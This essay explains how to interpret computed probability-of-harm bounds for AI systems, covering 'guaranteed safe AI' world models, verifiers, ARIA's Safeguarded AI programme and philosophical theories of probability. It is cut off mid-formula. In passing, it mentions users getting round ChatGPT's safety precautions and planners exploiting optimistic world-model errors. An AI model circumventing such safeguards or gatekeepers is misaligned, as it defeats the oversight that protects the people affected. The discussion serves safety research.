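# What a Computed Probability of Harm Means: Interpreting Safety Bounds from Bayesian and Imprecise-Probability World Models

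## What a computed harm bound is and where its probabilities come from

A computed harm bound is a statement, worked out inside a mathematical model of the world, that the probability of a specified harm in a stated period is at most some number, such as one in a million per year. Safety engineers have long calculated similar figures for installations like nuclear plants. Some AI researchers now propose that developers do the same for AI systems before those systems take charge of things like power grids, where one mistake could hurt many people at once.

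Nobody can act on a computed harm bound without knowing what exposure it covers, which model it was computed under, and whose probability it is.

Exposure is the easiest missing detail to supply. "Per year" presumably means per system-year, which is one copy of the system operating for one year. A developer who runs a thousand copies for thirty years accumulates 30,000 system-years, and the same bound then only limits the total probability of harm to less than 3 per cent.

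An engineer computes a harm probability of one in a million from assumptions about how the power grid, the weather and the people who use electricity behave, because no instrument measures it directly. Another engineer with different assumptions gets a different number. If both leave cyberattacks out of their models, neither bound covers harm from cyberattacks.

The hard part of interpreting a harm bound is establishing whose probability it is. One person may mean that harm would occur less than once per million years of operating such a system, regardless of what anyone believes. Another may mean the confidence a well-informed assessor should have. A cautious regulator may want the highest probability among all the assessments the evidence permits, while a statistician may offer a number from a method that is wrong in at most one use in twenty. A model can support one of these claims without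 supporting the others.

### World model, specification, verifier

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of proposals for producing such bounds. Its seventeen authors include the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

The paper begins by criticising how AI models are tested. Developers currently check a model by trying to make it misbehave, but testers can miss things. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safety precautions within a day of release. The paper compares this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. The paper accepts that testing can produce an estimated failure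 rate. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But if other motorists start to drive more aggressively around such cars, the inference may no longer hold. The paper therefore proposes basing the guarantee on an explicit model of the surroundings, and it calls for three components.

The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options from level 0 to level 5. At level 0, the only assumptions about the world are those implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a learned simulator whose workings people can't inspect. Level 2 uses machine-learned causal models that people test against models from the scientific literature, and level 3 uses causal models that human experts have fully audited. Level 4 uses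 models formally proven to be faithful simplifications of physics. At level 5, the safety requirement must hold in every possible world, so no model is necessary. One system can mix levels, for example by using strict models for its sensors and looser ones for the people around it.

The *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. Specifications also range from none at all, through rules in ordinary language that another AI interprets, to a complete encoding of everything humans might want in any context. To write one, somebody has to decide what counts as harm. Blackouts happen even on grids that no AI controls, so a useful specification for a grid controller has to separate the blackouts the controller causes from those that would have happened anyway.

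The *verifier* establishes how well the AI system meets the specification, relative to the world model. Its guarantee can be a formal proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation (meaning the correct probability cannot be higher), or an estimate of such a bound that converges to the correct value with more computation. The difference matters when reading a certificate, because a converging estimate can still be too low when the computation stops.

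The authors place verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Levels 0 to 5 cover either no quantitative guarantee or some kind of testing. The remaining levels are as follows:

| Level | What the verifier does | What its user has after a finite run |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Probabilistic inference that would cover every possible input if it ran for ever | An estimate, at an unknown distance from the right value |
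| 7 | The same coverage in the limit, with the search starting where trouble seems likeliest | An estimate that has met the suspected failures early |
| 8 | Adds a formula for how much of the state space the search has covered so far | An estimate with a known remainder |
| 9 | Computes a sound upper bound; a proof that the probability is zero also counts | A ceiling on the probability of failure |
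| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check | The same ceiling, open to human checking |

The authors consider guarantees strong only at levels 8, 9 and 10. They think level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because a checking program of a few hundred lines can confirm a proof that no human could follow.

In describing level 9, they write that the "true probability" of failure is at most the verifier's figure, but they qualify the case where that figure is zero with "relative to the world model". The qualification matters because a sound verifier rules out errors of calculation but doesn't protect against a model that is wrong about the grid.

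Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how errors in the world model weaken a safety proof. If a system has been proved to meet its specification in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then one should believe that the system will meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For example, a controller that acts once an hour takes 8,760 steps in a year. If ε is one in a million, the formula gives about 0.991 for the year. That leaves a failure probability of up to about 0.9 per cent, almost nine thousand times a yearly limit of one in a million, even though the proof is flawless. To keep the yearly figure under that limit, ε would have to be about one in nine billion per step. This value has to come from somebody's judgement of the model, because the proof cannot supply it.

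A world model can be accurate on average and still be wrong in the few situations the AI steers towards. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned world models, that a planner searching for good actions can end up favouring the ones whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

A sceptic can also doubt that anyone will build an accurate enough model of something as complicated as a society with an AI in it. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. First, the model can represent its own uncertainty, so a poor model yields a weak guarantee. Second, an AI that could reliably carry out long, dangerous plans would be evidence that good prediction is possible. Third, every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. The last reply seems right to me, though limited.

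The one about dangerous AI is weaker because it suggests that accurate prediction is possible but doesn't show that people could inspect the predictor. The authors expect a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy wherever a model has to include human behaviour.

Dalrymple and colleagues address that trade-off by not predicting people in detail. The world model lists ways a person might behave without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier must check the specification against each one. This is Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, meaning uncertainty to which nobody assigns a single probability. Bayesian uncertainty is expressed as probabilities that people revise as evidence arrives. Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to handle both, and they call finding a satisfactory way to do so a key challenge.

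### ARIA's programme

The largest attempt to build all this is British, at least among those that have published their plans in comparable detail.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government body that funds risky research, has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI. In the programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) described a "gatekeeper", an AI that keeps an autonomous agent within agreed limits. The gatekeeper would have to prove that the agent satisfied its specification, such as an upper bound on the probability that it injures someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. He suggested balancing electricity grids as one early demonstration, and the plan aimed for verifier levels 7 to 9 for its safety guarantees. The University of Oxford announced in *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first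 AI* (2025) that nine research teams across the UK had joined the applications part of the programme by April 2025.

ARIA then changed the plan because AI was advancing faster than expected. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said that every recent frontier model had exceeded his expectations, and that many of the capabilities his machine-learning strand was meant to develop would probably arrive without it. ARIA cancelled the strand and, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, also dropped a planned funding round for cyber-physical applications, in which software steers physical equipment.

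Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, set out a new course in May 2026 in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis. It redirects £18 million from machine learning to tooling and makes cybersecurity the first application. Ammann still wants a framework that allows for both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and her example of a specification is still an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. She also wants to extend formal modelling to "imprecise" probabilistic systems, where the modeller gives sets or ranges instead of exact probabilities.

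Since then, new funding has gone to proofs about software and hardware. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page lists a call, open since 4 September 2026, for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs under clearly stated assumptions, and ARIA is backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. In its cybersecurity call, ARIA (2026) said formal methods deliver mathematical proof that a system's behaviour stays within its specification. Such a proof need not include a probability of harm. Ammann lists energy dispatch and grid modelling among possible applications, but the programme ends in late 2027, and its certified harm bound for a working power grid is still only planned.

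### Chances, weights and sets of weights

An example with invented numbers shows where the probabilities in such a bound come from. An AI system controls a power grid, harm means a major blackout that the controller causes, and the regulator limits the probability of harm to one in a million per year. The engineers' world model contains two theories, each a complete hypothesis that gives a definite probability to every outcome. The probability of harm per year is 1 in 100 million under Theory A and 1 in 1,000 under Theory B.

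Theories A and B might differ on whether the safeguards fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components each fail with probability at most 1/n, and fail independently, then both fail with probability at most 1/n². With n = 10,000, this gives theory A's bound of 1 in 100 million. Theory B could be the hypothesis that a hidden shared fault disables both safeguards about once in a thousand years.

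The figures 1 in 100 million and 1 in 1,000 are *chances*, probabilities that a theory presents as facts about the grid. Wang and colleagues call this randomness in the environment aleatoric uncertainty. More data would not remove it. If B is true, engineers could know the fault's exact average frequency and still not know whether it will occur this year.

Uncertainty about which theory is true (Wang and colleagues' word for uncertainty about the model is epistemic) is a different matter, and data can shrink it. An assessor can express it as *credence*, a degree of belief in the form of a probability, and spread that credence over the theories as weights that add up to 1. The weights that the assessor holds before taking the data into account are the *prior*. Suppose the engineers give B a prior weight of 0.01, and A the remaining 0.99. The weights they hold afterwards are the *posterior*,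 and Bayes' rule leads from one to the other:

P(T | D) = P(D | T) × P(T) / P(D)

Here P(T) is the prior weight of theory T, and P(D | T) is the probability of the observed data D under T. P(D) is the average of P(D | T) over all theories, weighted by their priors. Dividing by P(D) makes the posterior weights sum to 1. A theory gains weight if the data are more probable under it than under its rivals on average.

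In the grid example, the data are about 20 times as likely under A as under B. Only the ratio matters, so we can use likelihoods of 20 for A and 1 for B. The posterior weight of B is then 0.01 × 1 / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 20), or about 0.0005. A single year without a blackout could not have produced this shift, because a harmless year has probability 0.999 even under B. The data must concern something else about which the theories make different predictions, such as how the two safeguards respond to small disturbances.

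The sum is easy to compute with two theories, but a realistic world model would contain too many for anyone to compute it exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approximating it with neural networks that learn to sample theories in proportion to their posterior weight, or with sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps a set of candidate theories and revises it as data arrive. Both methods should approach the correct posterior with more computation, so the weights at any given moment are estimates. Bengio and colleagues also use posteriors of this kind in theorems about harm under the unknown true theory.

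But the prior weight of 0.01 came from the engineers' judgement, and other assessors judge differently. Between them, they accept any posterior weight for B from 0.0001 to 0.01. With the same factor of 20, Bayes' rule implies that their priors ranged from about 0.002 to about 0.17. A set of probability distributions like this, used when the evidence does not single one out, is called a *credal set*. An event's upper probability is the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives it. Nobody has assigned weights to these distributions. Anyone who did could average them into a single posterior, which would replace the set.

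Dalrymple argues against averaging on the grounds that some spaces of possibilities have no probability measure, or even a standard way of spreading probability evenly over them. This argument applies better to human behaviour than to the grid example, where the assessors disagree about a single weight between 0 and 1 and an even spread is easy to write down. Even there, spreading probability evenly over the weight gives a different average from spreading it evenly over the weight's logarithm.

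In their formal definition, Dalrymple and colleagues let the world model return a set of probability distributions, such as a credal set. The specification must still return one value between 0 and 1 for each combination of AI policy and world model, so whoever writes it must also choose how to reduce chances, weights and sets of weights to one number. Dalrymple and colleagues make this choice for human behaviour, by requiring a check of every listed possibility, but they give no such rule for the weights on rival theories.

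In the grid example, a theory's harm rate is the probability of harm per year if that theory is true. Theory A's harm rate is one hundredth of the regulator's limit, and theory B's is a thousand times the limit. The engineers give B a weight of 0.0005, but other assessors would give it as little as 0.0001 or as much as 0.01. Does the controller meet the limit?

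## Reading the bound as a frequency or a physical propensity

If the regulator's limit is on how often blackouts happen, then the controller passes if Theory A is true and fails if Theory B is true. The assessors' disagreement doesn't affect this, because their opinions don't change how often the two safeguards fail together.

The frequency reading is attractive mainly because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. People who live on the grid care how often the lights go out. A company that certifies its own controller has an interest in thinking well of it, and a number that only measured the company's confidence would give the public little protection. Dalrymple and colleagues accordingly suggest that society could set safety levels with a "societal risk curve", which states how many adverse events of a given size may occur per year. Ideally, they would have such criteria set through collective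 deliberation. People who distrust each other's judgement can at least agree on what would count as breaking a limit stated as a rate.

A frequency requires a series of events, but a developer may run one copy of a controller for eighteen months and then update it. Philosophers disagree about what an objective probability would be in a single case like this.

### One controller, deployed once

The simplest account, finite frequentism, identifies a probability with a proportion among events that actually happen. The logician John Venn defended a frequency view of this general kind in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). For one controller running for one year, the actual frequency of harm is either 0 or 1. For a fleet of copies observed over 30,000 system-years, the lowest possible frequency above zero is 1 in 30,000, about 33 times the limit of one in a million per year. The fleet can therefore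 meet the limit only by causing no blackouts at all, which is stricter than what the regulator asked for.

The philosopher Alan Hájek collected fifteen arguments against finite frequentism in 1997. One is that with n trials, every probability has to be a multiple of 1/n. Another is that a finite frequentist can't call a record lucky. A dangerous controller might get through its eighteen months without an accident, but if probability is just the frequency in the record, its probability of an accident is zero by definition.

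A defender can reply that only actual blackouts hurt people. That is a good reason to count them, but the regulator has to decide before anyone switches the fleet on, and the count is complete only when the fleet has retired.

Richard von Mises and Hans Reichenbach, who developed frequency theories in the first half of the twentieth century, replaced the finite record with an endless sequence. Von Mises required that the proportion of a given outcome approach a fixed value, both in the whole sequence and in any subsequence picked without looking at the outcomes, such as every third year. That limiting value is the probability, and it can be any number from 0 to 1, not just the coarse fractions a finite record allows. The harm bound would then mean that if this controller ran on this grid forever under unchanged conditions, the proportion of years with a blackout would approach a value of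 at most one in a million. Von Mises accepted that a single event has no probability on his theory. Reichenbach allowed the limiting frequency to be applied to a single case, but only as a kind of wager.

No grid runs forever, so anyone who reads the bound as a frequency has to specify what stays the same throughout the imaginary sequence. Updating the controller ends the sequence for that version. The controller's surroundings also change, and Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should assume that they will, because powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations. For example, a controller that makes electricity cheaper may attract factories that use a lot of it, so conditions in its tenth year would differ from those in its first.

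Karl Popper, in papers of 1957 and 1959, attributed probability to the arrangement that produces a sequence rather than to the sequence itself, and called it a *propensity*. The controller, the grid and its operators would together have a tendency of a certain strength to produce a blackout, much as a glass is fragile whether or not it ever breaks. In *Single-case probabilities* (1991), David Miller calls this the only objectivist account available that makes proper sense of the probability of a single event. On a propensity reading, the bound is about this controller during its first year. An update creates a new arrangement whose propensity may differ, so the old bound no longer applies unless the developer can show that the update changed nothing relevant.

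In *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, Rosenthal finds two accounts in Popper's writings of how a propensity shows itself. According to the first, it produces a characteristic frequency when an experiment is repeated many times. Rosenthal objects that this frequency is not guaranteed, because a fair die can land on six every time, however often someone throws it. Such a run is extremely improbable, but saying so explains one probability by means of another. According to the second, the propensity acts in every single case, which leaves it unclear what a tendency of strength one in a million amounts to.

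Donald Gillies argues for a long-run theory of propensity in *Varieties of propensity*. The theory ties propensities to repeatable conditions, which makes them testable. But it is less useful for a controller that runs only once, and the single deployment was the reason for introducing propensities.

A regulator may not need to choose one account for every purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* suggests that we might regard the rival accounts as explications, which refine a concept to make it more useful. A regulator deciding whether to license a new controller needs something like a propensity, because the controller has no operating record yet. Actual frequencies are needed later, when the regulator audits a large fleet.

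### The reference class problem

Venn also saw that every individual belongs to many classes, each of which can have its own frequency. This is the reference class problem, and it is severe for new technology. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that grid controllers of all kinds have caused one major blackout per 20,000 system-years. This version of the model has run elsewhere for 400 system-years without causing any. AI systems of similar capability, taken across all industries, have caused a comparable accident once per 900 system-years. The new deployment belongs to all these classes, so its frequency of harm per system-year can correctly be given as 1 in 20,000, zero or 1 in 900, depending on the class.

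Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Here the narrowest class contains only 400 system-years. The class for this model version and the class of highly capable systems on similar grids may also overlap without either containing the other. Reichenbach held that someone who knows only the frequencies in two such classes can infer nothing about a case in their overlap and has to collect data there. For a first deployment, the overlap may contain only that deployment.

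Propensities don't avoid the reference class problem, since somebody has to say which features belong to the arrangement. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that every major interpretation of probability faces a version of it. His remedy is to treat conditional probability as the basic notion, so that a probability of harm is always a probability given certain conditions. This removes the demand for one correct, unconditional number, but it doesn't tell an engineer which conditions to use. In *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, Hájek (2023) adds that all the relevant evidence intuitively determines the right class, but it is unclear how to tell which evidence is relevant without appealing to probabilities. For example, an engineer who sorts grids by the software in their safeguards already thinks that the software affects the probability of failure.

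A world model partly resolves this problem. Its state variables, the quantities it tracks, determine which deployments count as alike, and deployments with the same values get the same harm probability. To that extent, the model just fixes a class. A verifier can go further by proving the bound separately for every starting state in the model. If the probability of harm is at most one in a million from each state, it is also at most one in a million in any class made up of those states, whatever their proportions, so nobody has to choose between such classes.

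This works only for differences that the model records. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract model can be easier to verify but less accurate in its predictions. Suppose a model includes demand and weather but omits the software in the safeguards. Among 2,000 grids that the model does not distinguish, one has the same faulty software in both safeguards and a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 per year. The others have a rate of 1 in 100 million. Across all 2,000 grids, the frequency of harm is about 5 in 10 million per year, which is under the limit. The faulty grid's rate is a thousand times the limit, but the model assigns it the same below-limit probability as the others.

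An ideal reference class would contain no hidden subgroup like this, because the probability of harm would be the same in every possible subgroup. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) points out that nobody can find or even verify such a class with finite data and computation, since the requirement covers all possible divisions. The paper argues that statistical methods that make predictions for many individuals at once are more promising, but these methods are of little use to a country with one national grid.

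Causal models look more promising. *The propensity theory* (2007) claims to solve the reference class problem by restating propensities in terms of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's approach to causality. Pearl's models describe how each variable depends on its direct causes, and therefore what would happen if someone intervened. On this approach, the relevant features are the causes of harm, whether or not anyone has statistics on them. That is a good argument for building world models out of causes, but a causal model can leave one out. In the grid example, Theory A leaves out the shared fault. If the fault exists, Theory A's reference class is too wide, and the theory has no variable that could narrow it.

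### Why the weights on theories are not propensities

Propensities face another objection, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys raised in 1985. It concerns conditional probabilities that run backwards in time, and Humphreys, in *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*, returned to it later. A source emits a photon towards a half-silvered mirror, which lets some photons through and reflects others. Say the photon has a probability of 0.5 of reaching the mirror, and a photon that reaches it has a probability of 0.5 of passing through. The probability that it passes through is then 0.25. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a photon reached the mirror, given that it passed through:

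0.5 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1

If the photon passed through the mirror, the probability that it reached the mirror is 1, since it couldn't have passed through otherwise. But propensities are supposed to be tendencies that produce events. Passing through happens after arrival and can't affect it, so the propensity to arrive, given that the photon passes through, should still be 0.5. The same conditional quantity can't be both 1 and 0.5, so Humphreys concluded that propensities do not obey the standard rules of probability.

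*Conditional probabilities and Humphreys' Paradox* replies that propensities exist only relative to a set-up, and that within a set-up they obey the ordinary rules. The value of 1 is then a ratio of two propensities of the whole set-up, and need not be read as the later event's tendency to produce the earlier one. Hájek reports that Gillies also thinks propensities can obey the standard probability calculus despite the paradox. *A Critique of Empiricist Propensity Theories* (Suárez 2014) argues that a variant of the paradox arises for Gillies's theory, and that the solution is to stop identifying propensities with probabilities. A propensity would then be a property that gives rise to probabilities, as the shape of a die gives rise to the probabilities of its faces. Humphreys thinks that none of the replies he reviewed removes the paradox's main consequence.

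The reply about set-ups seems good enough for a harm bound, which reasons forwards from the controller's actions to a blackout. The paradox matters more for the weights on the theories. Engineers who test the safeguards and then revise the weight of Theory B reason backwards, from a test result to a fault that either existed before the test or didn't. The test has no tendency to create the fault. So even if the harm rates of 1 in 100 million and 1 in 1,000 are propensities, the weight of 0.0005 on Theory B can't be a propensity of this grid.

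### From known chance to belief

The philosopher David Lewis offered an account of chance that doesn't rely on endless sequences or tendencies. He defined chances as the probabilities in whichever summary of everything that ever happens in the world, past and future, best balances simplicity, informativeness and fit. Simplicity and informativeness conflict because adding information tends to make a summary longer. A summary that contains probabilities fits the world better the more probable it makes what actually happened.

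On this best-system account, a grid controller that runs for eighteen months can have a yearly harm probability of one in a million, because the number can follow from general regularities about relays, weather and software across the whole of history. How well this works depends on whether the best summary of that history includes regularities that apply to such controllers. Relays fail often enough to form a pattern, but a design fault shared by two new safeguards may not occur often enough to form one.

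Lewis also asked why anyone should care about chance when deciding what to believe. In Lewis (1980), in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, he proposed the Principal Principle, which says that a known chance should fix one's credence. *Lewis on chance*, a set of teaching notes, gives the ingredients of his first version, which comes to:

C(A | X and E) = x

C is any reasonable credence function before evidence comes in, A is an event such as a blackout next year, and X is the proposition that the chance of A is now x. E is any other admissible evidence, which roughly means evidence that bears on A only through A's chance. Past maintenance records are normally admissible, but a reliable message from next year saying that the blackout happened is not. An engineer who knew that Theory A was true should therefore have a credence of 1 in 100 million in a blackout next year, even if the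 last storm made her nervous.

The best-system account makes this easy to understand in ordinary cases. *From Chance to Credence* explains that if the best theory gives heads a probability of 0.5, about half of all tosses must land heads, which is a reason to give the next toss a credence of 0.5. This explanation does not establish the full principle, partly because some events, such as a new controller's first year, do not have many duplicates as coin tosses do.

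Lewis later found a problem with combining the two ideas. If the yearly chance of a blackout is 1 in 1,000, there is a tiny chance that blackouts will happen every year from now on. But in that future the best summary of history would give a higher chance, so the chance would not have been 1 in 1,000. Someone certain that the chance is 1 in 1,000 must therefore rule that future out, yet the principle requires her to give it a small positive credence. In 1994 Lewis concluded that a New Principle should replace the old one. Vranas (2002), in *Have Your Cake and Eat It Too*, argues that the Principal Principle can survive even if a reformulation that Lewis thought equivalent cannot. The New Principle's correction would normally be far too small for a grid controller to notice.

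Wallmann and Williamson (2019) show that when chances inform degrees of belief, subjective Bayesianism, which leaves assessors largely free to choose their priors, violates ordinary standards of what is reasonable. They trace this to a tension between the Principal Principle and the usual assumption that conditional degrees of belief are conditional probabilities.

None of this tells the engineers what to believe while they don't know the chance. The standard extension of the principle is to average the possible chances, weighted by one's credence in each:

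0.0005 × 1/1,000 + 0.9995 × 1/100,000,000 ≈ 5 in 10 million

The result is below the regulator's limit, but it doesn't match how often the controller causes blackouts under either theory. It is about 50 times the frequency under Theory A and about 1/2,000 of the frequency under Theory B. Over 30,000 system-years, a fleet would cause an average of 0.0003 blackouts if A is true and 30 if B is true, whereas the averaged figure implies about 0.015.

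The same sum gave a real frequency for the 2,000 grids because one of them had the fault. Here there is one design, which either has the fault or doesn't, and the 0.0005 measures how strongly the engineers believe it does.

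## Reading the bound as a degree of belief

The averaged figure, called the *predictive harm probability*, makes more sense as a statement of how strongly the engineers should expect a blackout next year. Its more exact value is 5.1 in 10 million, and about 98 per cent of that comes from Theory B, which the engineers think is almost certainly false. If they had never thought of Theory B, they would have reported 1 in 100 million for the same controller.

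The best argument for reading the bound as a degree of belief is that it helps a regulator decide whether to license one controller for one grid. Telling her that the answer depends on which theory is true doesn't help, because she doesn't know which one is. Refusing the license isn't necessarily safe, since the old control system may cause blackouts too. She needs a probability for this deployment that takes account of everything known about it, and a degree of belief can include evidence that doesn't provide a frequency, such as design reviews and laboratory tests. She can then use that probability to weigh costs. If a major blackout would cost £2 billion, the expected loss next year is about £1,000, which she can compare with what the controller saves.

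De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, started from the observation that everybody forms conjectures, judges how probable they are, and acts accordingly.

Averaging can still mislead. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares averaging to a vote in a committee where one unknown member has the correct theory. The vote goes well if the majority agrees with that member about the harm, but the correct member can be outvoted. A Bayesian can answer that the regulator doesn't know which member is correct, and that the average at least weights the minority's warning by its credibility.

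### Prices for bets

Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently developed the theory of probability as degree of belief in the 1920s. Both needed a way to measure belief. Ramsey rejected the idea that a strong belief is a strong feeling, since people feel almost nothing about the things they take for granted. He proposed measuring a belief by how far someone is prepared to act on it, and a bet is a convenient action to observe.

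Gillies's chapter *The subjective theory* describes a bet that measures a person's degree of belief. A psychologist asks an engineer to name a number q for some event, and only then chooses a stake S. The engineer pays q × S and receives S if the event happens. But the psychologist may choose a negative S, which makes the engineer the seller of the bet. Because the engineer doesn't know which side she will be on when she names q, a figure that is too high or too low could cost her money. De Finetti defined probability by this kind of bet, and his paper *La prévision* (1937) became the classic source for it.

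So far, the engineer can name any numbers she likes. The *Dutch book argument* is meant to show why her numbers should obey the rules of probability. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money for one side whatever happens. Suppose the engineer would pay 51p for a ticket worth £1 if a safeguard fails its next test, and 51p for a ticket worth £1 if it passes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* uses the same prices in dollars. A bookmaker sells her both tickets for £1.02. Exactly one will pay out, so she loses 2p either way. If she had priced each ticket at 49p, he could have bought both from her for 98p and collected £1. She avoids a guaranteed loss only if the two prices add up to £1.

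The same reasoning works for any list of events of which exactly one must happen. If the bookmaker sets the same stake S on each, his gain is

S × (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ − 1)

whichever event happens. Unless the numbers add up to 1, he can make this positive by choosing the sign of S. Bets that both sides call off if some condition fails lead in a similar way to the multiplication rule, P(E and F) = P(E | F) × P(F). There is also a converse result, which says that nobody can make a Dutch book against someone whose numbers obey the rules. De Finetti called such numbers *coherent*.

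The predictive harm probability follows from these rules. To be coherent, an engineer who gives Theory B a weight of 0.0005 and accepts the two harm rates must assign a blackout a probability of 5.1 in 10 million.

Using Bayes' rule to revise the weights requires a further argument, because the bets take place at different times. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of someone who assigns a piece of evidence a probability of 0.2, and a claim a probability of 0.5 if the evidence turns up, but who will move to 0.6 when he sees the evidence. He buys a ticket from a bookmaker for 2 cents that pays 10 cents if the evidence turns up. He also sells the bookmaker, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and this sale is called off if the evidence doesn't turn up. If the evidence doesn't turn up, he loses 2 cents. If it does, he gains 8 cents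 on the first ticket, but he is now willing to buy back the second for 60 cents and loses 10 cents on it, so he again loses 2 cents overall.

One could object that the engineer can refuse to bet, and that losing money to a bookmaker is a practical misfortune rather than a mistake about safeguards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Ramsey mentioned the bookmaker only in passing, and that philosophers still argue about what he meant to show. Ramsey also complained that the choices of someone who breaks the rules would depend on how the options were described to her. This problem matters more to a regulator, because if her numbers are incoherent, a developer could get a different decision by describing the same risk differently.

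### What odds of a million to one ask of the bettor

At a probability of 5.1 in 10 million, a ticket that pays £1 million if the controller causes a blackout next year is worth 51p. Theory B accounts for 50p of that and Theory A for the other 1p. At the regulator's limit, the ticket would be worth £1.

The engineer's price for the bet is honest only if she is willing to take either side. As the seller, she would receive about 51p and owe £1 million if the lights went out, which few engineers could pay. De Finetti wanted stakes kept small for this reason, but Ramsey pointed out that people don't bother about trivial sums. If the prize were £1,000, for example, a price at the regulator's limit would be a tenth of a penny.

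The smallest coin also limits how finely a bet can measure probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a prize that divides into only 100 parts. Bets for that prize can't distinguish a logical contradiction from a fair coin landing heads eight times in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 256. A bettor who pays in pennies needs a prize of £1 million to distinguish Theory A's 1 in 100 million from zero.

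Some theorists avoid this by measuring stakes in utility, a scale of how much a person values an outcome, which has no smallest unit. Gillies thinks a satisfactory measure of utility is virtually impossible to find. The harm can also change what the prize is worth. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him £1 million if the world ended, when the money would have been worthless. A blackout is less drastic, but it still makes money less useful while shops can't take payment.

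De Finetti eventually dropped betting in favour of scoring rules, which penalise a forecast according to how far it was from what happened. Scoring rules don't help much with tiny probabilities. If the penalty is the squared error, an engineer who believes the probability is 1 in 1,000,000 but reports 1 in 1,000 raises her expected penalty by only about a millionth of the maximum.

It is more practical to ask about the parts. A weight of 0.0005 on Theory B corresponds to paying 50p for a ticket that pays £1,000 if the shared fault exists. People can think about that bet, and an inspection of the safeguards might settle it. The figure for the blackout then follows by coherence, so nobody has to judge it directly. This works less well for theories that no inspection could confirm. Gillies argues that betting can't measure belief in a universal scientific theory at all, and a hypothesis about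 how a grid behaves under every possible condition looks similar, because nobody could ever collect on a bet that it is true.

De Finetti admitted that exact degrees of belief are a fiction, but he thought the fiction useful as long as people remember that approximate premises lead to approximate conclusions. That is a fair defence of most uses of probability. It is less reassuring when the controller passes with a weight of 0.0005 on Theory B and fails with a weight of 0.001, because hardly anyone can tell those two degrees of belief apart.

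### Whose degree of belief the computer produces

In the betting scheme, a particular person names the price, so Gillies says subjectivists should speak of Ms A's probability or Mr B's, never of *the* probability. A world model's figure instead comes from a computer, which may have averaged over more theories than anyone could read.

The designers are the first candidates for holding this degree of belief, since they chose the theories and gave Theory B its prior weight of 0.01. If that weight reflects what they believe and they accept the likelihoods, coherence commits them to the result, even if it surprises them. But designers may also choose a prior to make the computation manageable, and then the output needn't be anyone's belief.

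Auditors have their own evidence and priors. One assessor in the grid example gives Theory B a posterior weight of 0.01, and so gets a predictive harm probability of about 1 in 100,000, ten times the limit. This assessor can check the developer's arithmetic, find no mistake, and still coherently refuse the licence.

The degree of belief could also belong to the AI itself, though this is a stranger reading. Bengio and colleagues study a system that maintains its own estimate of the posterior over theories and updates it by machine learning. A guardrail could then reject any action whose estimated risk of harm was too high. If, as Ramsey held, a belief is something one is prepared to act on, then a number used to decide which actions go ahead could arguably count as the system's degree of belief. But the system's estimates of the posterior at different moments may not fit together, so its working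 beliefs might be incoherent even though the exact posterior would be coherent.

The regulator would probably prefer the credence of an ideal reasoner who had all the evidence. The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends a similar concept, called evidential probability, though he doesn't define it as an ideal reasoner's credence. It measures how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis, regardless of what anyone believes. He assumes an initial distribution that reflects how plausible each hypothesis was before investigation, and he rejects demands for a procedure to measure it. Without such a procedure, an engineer can't tell whether a prior of 0.01 for the shared fault is right.

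Bayesians disagree about whether there is a right prior. *Subjective* Bayesians hold that any coherent prior is permissible, so two reasonable people with the same evidence may disagree. *Objective* Bayesians hold that reason narrows the choice much further, perhaps to a single prior. John Maynard Keynes thought that people could perceive logical relations of probability between propositions. Ramsey replied that he couldn't perceive them, and he suspected that others couldn't either, because they agreed so little about what the relations were.

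Rudolf Carnap later tried to define such relations by formula. If s cases have come up so far and s_j of them were of a given type, out of k possible types, he gave the next case a probability of being that type of

(s_j + λ/k) / (s + λ)

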